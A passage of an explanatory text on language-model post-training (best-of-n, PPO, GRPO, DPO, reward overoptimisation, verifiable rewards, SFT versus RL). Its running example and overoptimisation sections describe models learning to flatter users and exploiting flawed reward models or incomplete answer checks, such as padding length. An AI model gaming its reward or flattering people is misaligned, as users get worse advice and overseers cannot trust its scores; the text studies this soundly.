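$$\mathrm{KL}\le \ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives a divergence of about 1.57 nats for 12 replies and 2.05 for 20. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of replies, reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 replies.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula also overstates the divergence in the business plan example. With 12 draws, the user gets B 98.6 per cent of the time, and the divergence is 1.12 nats,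 while the formula gives 1.57. The formula is nearly exact when the model is very unlikely to write the same reply twice in n draws, which is normal for long replies.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that when the system draws n replies, the chosen one can beat a single ordinary reply at most n/(n + 1) of the time, judged by the score that selected it. This limit is 80 per cent for four draws, 92 for 12 and 95 for 20. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the first few draws, although every draw takes as much computation as the first. Developers can avoid this repeated computation by fine-tuning the model further on the winning replies, as Meta did for Llama 2.

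### The objective and its optimum

Reward training builds the preference for high scores into the model itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual goal as the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model ρ. For one prompt $x$, it is:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$$

The number β sets the penalty for each nat of divergence. With β = 1, an extra nat is worthwhile only if it raises the average score by more than 1. In the business-plan example, the reference model has an average score of 1.1 and no penalty, so its total is 1.1. A policy that always sends B has an average score of 2, but its divergence is ln(1/0.3), or 1.20, so its total is 0.80. The best policy lies between these two.

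To find it, define a new policy by multiplying each reply's reference probability by an exponential of its score:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

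Substituting this into the objective cancels ρ and leaves:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical. The best policy is therefore π*.

For the business plan with β = 1, the three products are 0.5 × e¹ = 1.36, 0.3 × e² = 2.22 and 0.2 × e⁰ = 0.20. Dividing each by their sum, 3.78, gives the probabilities in the second column of figures below.

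| | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, frank (score 1) | 50% | 36% | 18% | 24% |
| B, flattering (score 2) | 30% | 59% | 81% | 76% |
| C, evasive (score 0) | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Average score | 1.10 | 1.53 | 1.80 | 1.76 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Halving β moves most of the remaining probability to B. The frank reply becomes less common even though its score hasn't changed, because a higher-scoring alternative was already common enough to displace it.

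### What imitation makes available

The formula for the optimum multiplies the reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, so a reply that the reference model almost never writes can stay rare even with a high score. Suppose there is a fourth reply, D, which explains the losses kindly and suggests a higher price. Raters love it, and it scores 4. If the reference model writes D once in 10,000 attempts, the optimum at β = 1 writes it about once in 700. If better demonstrations had first raised D to one attempt in 20, the same reward would make it the most likely reply, at 43 per cent.

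Reward training can amplify only the replies that the imitation stage has made available, and the reward determines which of those gain probability. If raters had preferred frankness, so that A scored 2 and B scored 1, the optimal model at β = 1 would send A 78 per cent of the time and B 17 per cent, even with the same reference model.

The RLHF Book similarly describes post-training as a whole as a way to draw out abilities that the base model already has. One example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's second version changed the post-training but kept most of the pretraining the same, and its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. Reinforcement learning can also teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning that raise its scores on many tests, so the book does not conclude that post-training is superficial.

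Training can move a network past the limit set by the reference model. A network that becomes more likely to write kind openings and to suggest price changes may begin to combine them, as D does, even if it has hardly ever written D. The derivation ignores such effects because it assumes the probability of each reply can be adjusted separately.

### One PPO update

Developers can't compute the optimum directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible reply. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of 20 tokens. Instead, they sample replies from the policy and adjust its weights a little at a time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against thinking of this as supervised fine-tuning with a different loss. The policy learns from its own output, which changes as training proceeds.

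In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed the method that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. They tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, where an action is a movement, whereas in a language model each token is an action.

To begin an update, the policy generates replies to a batch of prompts. Suppose one reply is "Start today", followed by the closing marker. The policy gives these three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, while the reference model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. The reward model scores the complete reply at 2.

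The software then turns this score into a reward for each token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes a setup that adds the score to the last token's reward and subtracts a penalty from every token's reward. The penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. With that paper's usual β of 0.05, the penalties are 0.009, 0.069 and 0. Averaged over many sampled replies, the sum of these penalties equals β times the KL divergence.

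The training algorithm next computes the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. A separate network, called the value network or critic, forecasts the remaining reward at every token. If it forecast 1.50 at the start and the reply's total reward was 2 − 0.078 = 1.92, the first token has an advantage of 1.92 − 1.50 = 0.42. If it forecast 1.60 after "Start" and the remaining reward was 1.93, the advantage of "today" is 1.93 − 1.60 = 0.33. Because the forecast is subtracted, training favours replies that are better than the policy's usual output, rather than all replies with a positive score. In practice, developers often use a more elaborate estimate that combines forecasts from several points in the reply.

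The last step raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. Generating replies is expensive, so PPO takes several optimisation steps on the same batch. This can push the policy much too far, because the sampled replies describe the policy as it was before the first of those steps. PPO therefore uses the following objective for each token, where $q$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one and $\hat A$ is its advantage:

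$$\min\big(q\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(q,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of "today" from 0.40 to 0.48 improves the objective, but raising it further does not. If the advantage of "today" were negative, lowering its probability would improve the objective only down to 0.32. A change in the wrong direction still lowers the objective by the full amount, so training can always correct it. The policy then generates a new batch, and the cycle repeats.

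Schulman and colleagues compared versions of this objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy 0 and the best result 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82. Without clipping or any other limit, the average was −0.39, because training left the robot far worse than random on one task. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in each update, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model over the whole run.

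Ouyang and colleagues also added a term to InstructGPT's objective that mixed some pretraining into the reward training, so the policy kept learning to predict text while it was trained to earn reward.

The size of β is hard to judge on its own because its effect depends on the scale of the scores. With the scores in the business-plan example and a β of 0.05, a system trained to the optimum would send something other than B only about three times in a billion. A real training run may stop long before it reaches its optimum, so the length of the run can matter as much as β. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that runs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model benefited from a lower β of 0.0325, while runs with smaller reward models did not.

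### GRPO and group averages

PPO's value network is usually about as large as the policy and has to be trained alongside it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes it. The policy writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and the group's average score takes the place of the forecast. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes its use in training that company's general language model. If a group's scores are $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage of reply $i$ is:

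$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the policy answers the business-plan question four times, writing the flattering reply B once, the frank reply A twice and the evasive reply C once. The scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. B therefore has an advantage of 1.41, each copy of A has 0 and C has −1.41. Later in training, a group might contain three copies of B and one of A. A still scores 1, but its advantage is now −1.73 because the advantage depends on the scores of the other replies in the group.

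Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. Three replies that score 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98 get the same advantages as three that score 2, 1 and 0. Small differences in a reward model's scores may be mostly noise, and this step can make them count as much as large ones.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an edition of The RLHF Book, notes that GRPO often uses many more replies per prompt than PPO, because a reply's advantage only has meaning relative to the other replies. GRPO also usually subtracts the KL penalty from the training objective rather than from each token's reward. Its clipped step is much the same as PPO's.

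When every reply in a group has the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that this happens in mathematics whenever all the attempts succeed or all of them fail. The paper reports storing replies with non-zero advantages until there were enough for an update. This saves computation, but it doesn't help with a problem the policy never solves, because the policy has to produce at least one good reply before GRPO can make such replies more common.

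### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. It starts from the rearranged formula for the optimum, in which the reward equals β ln(π*/ρ) + β ln Z. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β ln Z, so that term cancels and DPO doesn't need Z, a sum too large to compute.

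In the business-plan example with β = 1, the optimum raises B from 0.30 to 0.587, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.67. It lowers A from 0.50 to 0.36, for which the logarithm is −0.33. The difference is 1, exactly the gap between their scores, so the policy's own probabilities contain the prediction that 73 of 100 raters will prefer B. DPO therefore trains the policy directly on the raters' choices, with the loss

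$$L=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\rho(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. This is the reward model's loss with β times a log ratio in place of each score. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

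"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO did, and it matched or beat existing methods on summaries and single-turn dialogue. It is also much simpler to run, which makes it attractive to developers who can't keep several large networks in memory.

These savings limit what DPO can learn from. It uses a fixed set of comparisons, usually between replies that the SFT model wrote. As the policy changes, it may start to write replies unlike any in the set, and DPO has no new scores to correct it. PPO could sample and score those replies, though the scores might be unreliable. A separate reward model can also score replies to prompts that no rater has seen, as in InstructGPT's last stage, while DPO needs a comparison for every prompt it uses.

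The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall while the preferred reply becomes less likely. Suppose B drops from 0.30 to 0.15 and A from 0.50 to 0.05. With β = 1, the loss on a vote for B falls from 0.69 to 0.18, even though B is now half as likely. Most of the probability is now on replies that nobody compared. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this likelihood displacement and recommends additional regularisation. To address the lack of fresh data, it recommends collecting new comparisons during training, or mixing new and stored ones. This restores some of the fresh data that DPO gave up, but also some of the work that DPO avoided.

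### Overoptimisation

All these methods make the policy better at producing replies that rate well by a learned standard, even where that standard is wrong. The learned score and real quality usually rise together early in training, but later the score can keep rising while quality falls. This overoptimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

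Measuring overoptimisation with human raters would be very expensive, because researchers would need a large set of new judgements at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of the raters. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the "gold" standard and labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and measured the gold score throughout.

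They described the results in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in the gold score followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning with PPO:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the initial improvement and $b$ the damage that builds up later. Their values differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for example, the gain in gold score under best-of-n is 0.8 at a divergence of 1 nat and reaches a peak of 1.25 at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. It falls back to 0.8 at 16 nats and to zero at 25. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at about 20 nats and falls more slowly.

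Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it predicted the results of a later test with up to 60,000 draws well. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small divergences, because its slope is infinite at zero.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from the reward than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

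PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit in nats that is safe for one method may not suit the other. In these experiments, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but not a higher gold score, so it did no more than stopping early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

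They describe two main ways a proxy goes wrong. In the milder one, the proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, a reply that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point above average. More optimisation still helps, at least when the noise follows a normal distribution. In the more serious one, training leads the policy to produce replies unlike those the proxy learned from. A proxy that has learned to favour length, for example, continues to reward extra text after it has become useless. The researchers attribute most of the eventual fall in the gold score to this problem. They had seen policies in InstructGPT's setting write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

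The experiment measures only the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels. If the labels are wrong, the gold score won't reveal it. Suppose most raters do choose the flattering reply B. A policy that moves towards B then improves on both the proxy and the gold score, and the curve shows no overoptimisation, even though the user gets worse advice. A better reward model would not prevent this, because it would predict the same choices more accurately.

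### Later measurements

DPO has the same problem even though it omits the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a test of DPO and related methods in which GPT-4 compared the policy's replies with human ones. The policy's win rate followed the same curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for reinforcement learning. That curve fit the results with half the typical error of a simple quadratic. Correcting the objective for length did not stop the win rate from falling and may have made the fall worse. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can start to fall before training has gone through the comparisons once, so stopping after one pass isn't necessarily safe.

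Gao, Schulman and Hilton had not found a clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model replies as having random true rewards with standard deviation σ, and ask how much any method could gain from M comparisons and a divergence of at most K. If p is the fraction of all replies that suit a given prompt, the gain can't exceed:

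$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Extra divergence therefore stops helping once K reaches roughly the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. Ten times as many comparisons would make only about 2.3 more nats useful. The gain grows even more slowly because of the square root. The formula gives the best result any method could achieve, so it levels off where a policy trained on a flawed proxy may get worse.

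To test the dependence on data, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest gold score they could reach by using the proxy to select replies. In the main test, the square root of ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1 per cent for M itself. The square root of ln M also fitted well when they added realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels.

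The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than it appears from these figures. Plain ln M explained 99.0 per cent in the same test, and it did slightly better than the square root with noisy labels and the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted stored replies without training any policy, and all their labels came from a model. Their results still support the general conclusion that more comparisons bring steadily smaller gains.

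### Slowing the decline

Developers can collect new judgements on the latest policy's replies and retrain the reward model, as OpenAI did in several rounds for ChatGPT. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated the benefit by assuming that their coefficients stay the same each round. Under that assumption, splitting a run of total distance $d$ into k rounds adds b × d × ln k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites later work by Wolf and colleagues, who found that retraining slows overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each round.

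*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reviews several other approaches. One estimates how uncertain each score is, so that training can give less weight to uncertain ones. For example, a developer could train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. If four models give a padded reply a score of 3 and the fifth gives it 0.5, the policy receives a reward of only 0.5. Other approaches merge the weights of several models, or retrain the reward model on data that separates relevant qualities from irrelevant ones. A group of reward models offers little protection when they all make the same mistake, as they probably would if they all learned from raters who liked flattery. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, concluded that such groups reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

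A developer can't tell from any of these methods when to stop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the final system with human judgements kept out of training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. The policy's score on the reward model it was trained against can't show when to stop, because it may rise throughout training.

### Answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the newer stage for tasks such as mathematics, and it replaces the learned reward with a program that checks the final answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule, in which an answer equivalent to the correct one earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. With GRPO, if two of eight attempts at a problem are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one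 is right, its advantage rises to 2.65, so a rare success influences training more than a common one.

A policy can't raise this reward by sounding confident or polished, so developers can train for much longer. According to the RLHF Book, DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million hours it used to pretrain the base model.

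A checkable reward can still be wrong if the check is incomplete. A program that checks only the final number gives full marks to a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. Tests for code can miss cases that matter to the person who runs it. These errors are easier to find and fix than a preference hidden in a reward model's weights, but reinforcement learning will exploit them in the same way.

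Open conversation still needs people's judgements or a learned reward. The RLHF Book gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply briskly tells them to practise and stop overthinking, while another acknowledges the stress and suggests one quick run-through, then rest. Both give reasonable advice, and no program can decide which is right for this person.

Software can record a sale or a changed answer in an opinion survey as 1 or 0, so persuasion resembles a task with a checkable reward, but the results come in much more slowly. A program can check millions of sums in the time it takes one person to read a sales pitch, and training needs a new result for every reply the policy tries. Developers of persuasive systems can avoid this delay by training a network to predict how people will respond, but that again gives the policy a learned score to exploit.

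## What imitation and feedback each change in an assistant

Most assistants go through both kinds of training before release, so researchers can't tell from the finished system alone which kind produced a given habit. To separate the effects, they test a model after each stage or train copies of one model by different methods.

### InstructGPT stage by stage

Ouyang and colleagues compared four systems on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Contractors liked the RLHF model most, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a few good examples placed before the prompt, and plain GPT-3. At 175 billion parameters, the RLHF model beat plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons and GPT-3 with examples in 71 per cent. Contractors even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to plain GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size.

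The RLHF model beat the SFT model about 73 per cent of the time, which is the best single measure of what reward training added. The result reflects more than the difference in method, because the RLHF model also drew on tens of thousands of extra human rankings.

The effect of imitation depended on what the model imitated. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks. The resulting models beat the SFT model only 30 and 27 per cent of the time, respectively. Such collections favour tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18 per cent of customers' requests, compared with about 57 per cent for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

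Imitation and reward training affected accuracy differently. On tasks where the answer should use only a supplied text, such as summaries, GPT-3 made up information 41 per cent of the time and the RLHF models 21 per cent. OpenAI's 2022 announcement of the models instead gives 17 per cent for RLHF, and 8 per cent for the SFT model. Imitation therefore accounted for the whole improvement, and reward training reversed part of it. The announcement shows the opposite pattern on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where GPT-3 scored 22 per cent, the SFT model 21 and the RLHF model 41.

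The SFT model's low rate of made-up information may be partly due to short replies. In a separate test of toxic language, it was the least toxic model but also the least preferred, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was writing very short or degenerate replies.

The RLHF model also followed instructions closely in that test. Compared with GPT-3, it produced about 25 per cent less toxic text when the prompt asked for respectful language, about as much when it didn't, and far more when the prompt asked for toxic text.

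Reward training also made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax. Increasing the KL penalty never fully reversed the declines on the two reading tests they examined, and it substantially lowered the reward. Mixing pretraining text into the reward stage worked better, reducing every decline. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, but still trailed it in translation and reading comprehension.

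### Unfamiliar prompts and repetitive answers

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tests models trained with SFT and RLHF on prompts unlike those used in training. The models were versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMa, and GPT-4 judged their outputs. Models trained to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise news articles, and models trained on simple instructions had to follow instructions with several dependent steps.

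RLHF beat SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. It is less clear whether RLHF also generalised better, because a model that starts ahead can stay ahead even if its performance drops just as much on unfamiliar prompts. On news articles, performance dropped by about the same amount with both methods. On the multi-step instructions, the hardest change in the study, it dropped much less with RLHF. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this could explain why RLHF models do well with the public, whose requests often differ from the training data.

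The drawback was less varied output. The researchers drew 16 summaries of each of 500 texts and measured how much the wording and meaning varied. The RLHF model's summaries of the same text were much more alike than the SFT model's. Its summaries of different texts were also slightly more alike, which suggests that it tended toward a particular style whatever the text. A third measure, based on whether sentences contradicted or implied one another, showed no real difference. Early tests on the instruction-following models also showed no real difference, but their longer replies made variety harder to measure.

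The business-plan example shows why some loss of variety is to be expected. Two users would get the same kind of reply (frank, flattering or evasive) 38 per cent of the time from the reference model, and 69 per cent of the time from the optimal policy for β = 0.5. Kirk and colleagues found that variety fell further when they raised β, although by the formula a higher β should restore some variety by keeping the policy closer to the reference model. The formula describes a fully trained policy with perfect control over each reply, so it may not accurately predict the results of a real training run.

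Imitation can narrow a model's output too. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares a moderately fine-tuned model with one trained until its loss was almost zero. The second model put nearly all its probability on a single token at each position. It solved slightly more mathematics problems on the first attempt, 15.8 per cent against 15.2, but with several attempts per problem it solved only 27.0 per cent, against 30.5 for the moderately trained model. Reward training needs varied attempts to choose between, so the second model was a worse starting point for it.

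### When the rules change after training

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and two tasks with answers a program can check. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to navigate city streets, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. In both tests, the prompt stated the new rule.

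Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation. The figures are the percentages of card games solved and navigation steps taken correctly under the new rules.

| Test | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
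| Navigation, with street images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL still depended on imitation. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, every run failed because the model's rambling replies contained no answer the program could grade. RL also did not fix a model that had been given too much SFT and kept applying the old rule.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained models to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then told them to answer with the numbers 1 to 4. The models' scores collapsed. When the researchers gave the same new instructions but marked the answers by the old rule, the scores were almost as high as in training. The models could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the instructions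 about how to answer, which had never changed during training.

The researchers fixed this by using four random words for the directions in each training example and explaining them in the prompt. Models trained this way could handle new names. To prepare models for harder puzzles, the researchers added demonstrations with worked reasoning. Imitation with both changes matched or beat RL on their tasks. However, the worked reasoning came from a model they had first trained with RL on the same tasks, so this part of the result shows that imitation can pass on what a model has learned through RL.

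Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data. In RL, the model typically generates eight attempts at each problem, while in SFT it gets one correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning. RL raised its average score on those 12 from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one solution per problem matched RL in mathematics but scored lower than RL on the other kinds of reasoning.

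Hou and colleagues then used as many examples for SFT as they had for RL, about 138,000. About 98,000 of these reached a wrong answer, but including them helped, perhaps because many of their intermediate steps were right. SFT now did about as well as RL outside mathematics. It did better than RL when 90 per cent of the examples came from the RL-trained model and 10 per cent from a larger model. Larger datasets also contained more of the rare ways of solving a problem, and Hou and colleagues think this is why the larger datasets helped.

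Some of these gains may reflect the form of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2 per cent, about what guessing would give. The RL model scored 45.7 per cent, and a model trained on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1 per cent. Even a model that had forgotten the facts would score higher than 1.1 per cent by guessing, so the model trained on solutions probably did not give its answers in the form the test required.

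The slogan is therefore too strong, as imitation generalised well with varied prompts and enough examples, though its best results relied on examples from an RL-trained model. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) makes a similar argument for models that handle images, and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. In all these studies, the reward came from checking the answer, so they provide little evidence about reward models trained on people's preferences. Kirk and colleagues provide more direct evidence about those.

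### Forgetting under each method

A model can also lose old abilities while learning new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used either RL or SFT to train a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated skills. They ran dozens of versions of each method to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The old skills barely changed with RL but deteriorated with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

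They argue that this happens because a task usually has many good solutions, and RL finds one near the model's existing behaviour. Suppose a developer wants the business-plan adviser to stop flattering people and accepts any other reply. Reweighting the frank and evasive replies the model already writes gives 71 per cent frank and 29 per cent evasive, with a KL divergence of 0.36 nats. Training on demonstrations that always use a stock refusal, which the model would have written once in 1,000 attempts, also ends the flattery, but the divergence is 6.9 nats.

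How far a model diverged from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much it forgot, whichever method the researchers used. This divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 per cent in the language models. In the small experiment, the researchers could work out which demonstrations solved the task with the least divergence, and models trained on those with SFT forgot even less than models trained with RL. Models trained with SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model forgot about as much as those trained with RL. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than the training formula, which agrees with the replies to Chu and colleagues.

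*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting with SFT than with RL. One might expect the opposite, because SFT spreads probability over everything in the demonstrations, while RL concentrates it on the best replies. The paper used a simple simulation to explain the result. In the simulation, RL could forget more when the starting policy had one cluster of behaviour, but when it had several, as a language model probably does, RL could move one cluster and leave the others alone.

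Two studies complicate this account. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that the network learned to answer science questions faster with SFT than with RL, but that SFT disrupted more of its existing internal circuits. It also reports that divergence in the outputs did not fully predict the forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that RL caused a negligible loss of instruction-following in the reasoning models it examined.

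By contrast, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found that models that handle text and images forgot earlier tasks badly when trained with standard RL on a series of different tasks. The usual KL penalty is computed only on prompts from the current task, so behaviour on earlier tasks can drift without being penalised. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, found that replies with the same reward differed widely in their distance from the previous policy, and that this distance correlated strongly with forgetting. A reward for correctness alone does not favour replies closer to the previous policy.

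The evidence for RL's advantage is thus strongest for a single new task with a checkable answer. The reward stage lowered InstructGPT's scores on standard tests, despite its KL penalty. Developers can also reduce forgetting without a reward. According to the research review in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), SFT causes less forgetting when its examples resemble the model's own output, and in one recent method the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a demonstration.

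### Selecting a manner or adding an ability

Researchers disagree about whether post-training mainly selects behaviour already present in the base model or adds abilities it lacked. The LIMA experiment supported selection indirectly, by showing that training on 1,000 examples could produce a capable assistant. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for direct evidence. They had Llama 2's chat version, trained with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in a reply, they gave the base model the prompt and the reply up to that point, then checked how it ranked the token the chat version had chosen.

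The token the chat model chose was the base model's most likely token 77.7 per cent of the time and among its three most likely 92.2 per cent. Most of the remaining tokens set the style of the reply or began a warning or refusal, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Words that carried facts were usually the base model's most likely tokens. The two models differed most at the start of a reply. In one example, the base model could answer a question about dog breeds fluently once the reply had begun "Thank you for asking! The". Two other chat models, trained by imitation alone, showed much the same pattern.

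The researchers then tried to get the same manner without fine-tuning, by giving base models a general instruction and three example answers in a friendly, well-organised style. Strong base models prompted this way matched or beat the versions that developers had fine-tuned, including Llama 2's largest chat model.

The token counts understate the change. In a 200-token reply, 7.8 per cent is about 16 tokens, and one of them can determine the rest of the reply. If the chat version writes "cannot" where the base model would have written "can", the base model would probably predict every later word of the refusal. The base model was also continuing a good reply begun by another model. The experiment is strong evidence that the base model already had both the knowledge and the manner, but it doesn't show that the base model could have planned the reply itself.

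Evidence for new abilities comes mainly from reasoning tasks. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) measured how many problems a model could solve given several attempts at each. SFT on solutions from outside sources raised this number well above the base model's. RL made the first attempt more reliable, but it reduced the variety of answers more than SFT did and left more problems that the model never solved. On this evidence, imitation can add an ability when the demonstrations contain something new, while RL mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it can already find.

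RL plays a larger role in other results. In Chu and colleagues' card game, it improved both the model's reading of the cards and its arithmetic, although the reward depended only on the final answer. The RLHF Book rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis because of RL's gains in reasoning, but still attributes most of a finished model's potential to the base model. It compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which a team gains more from months of adjustments to the same chassis than from a new chassis.

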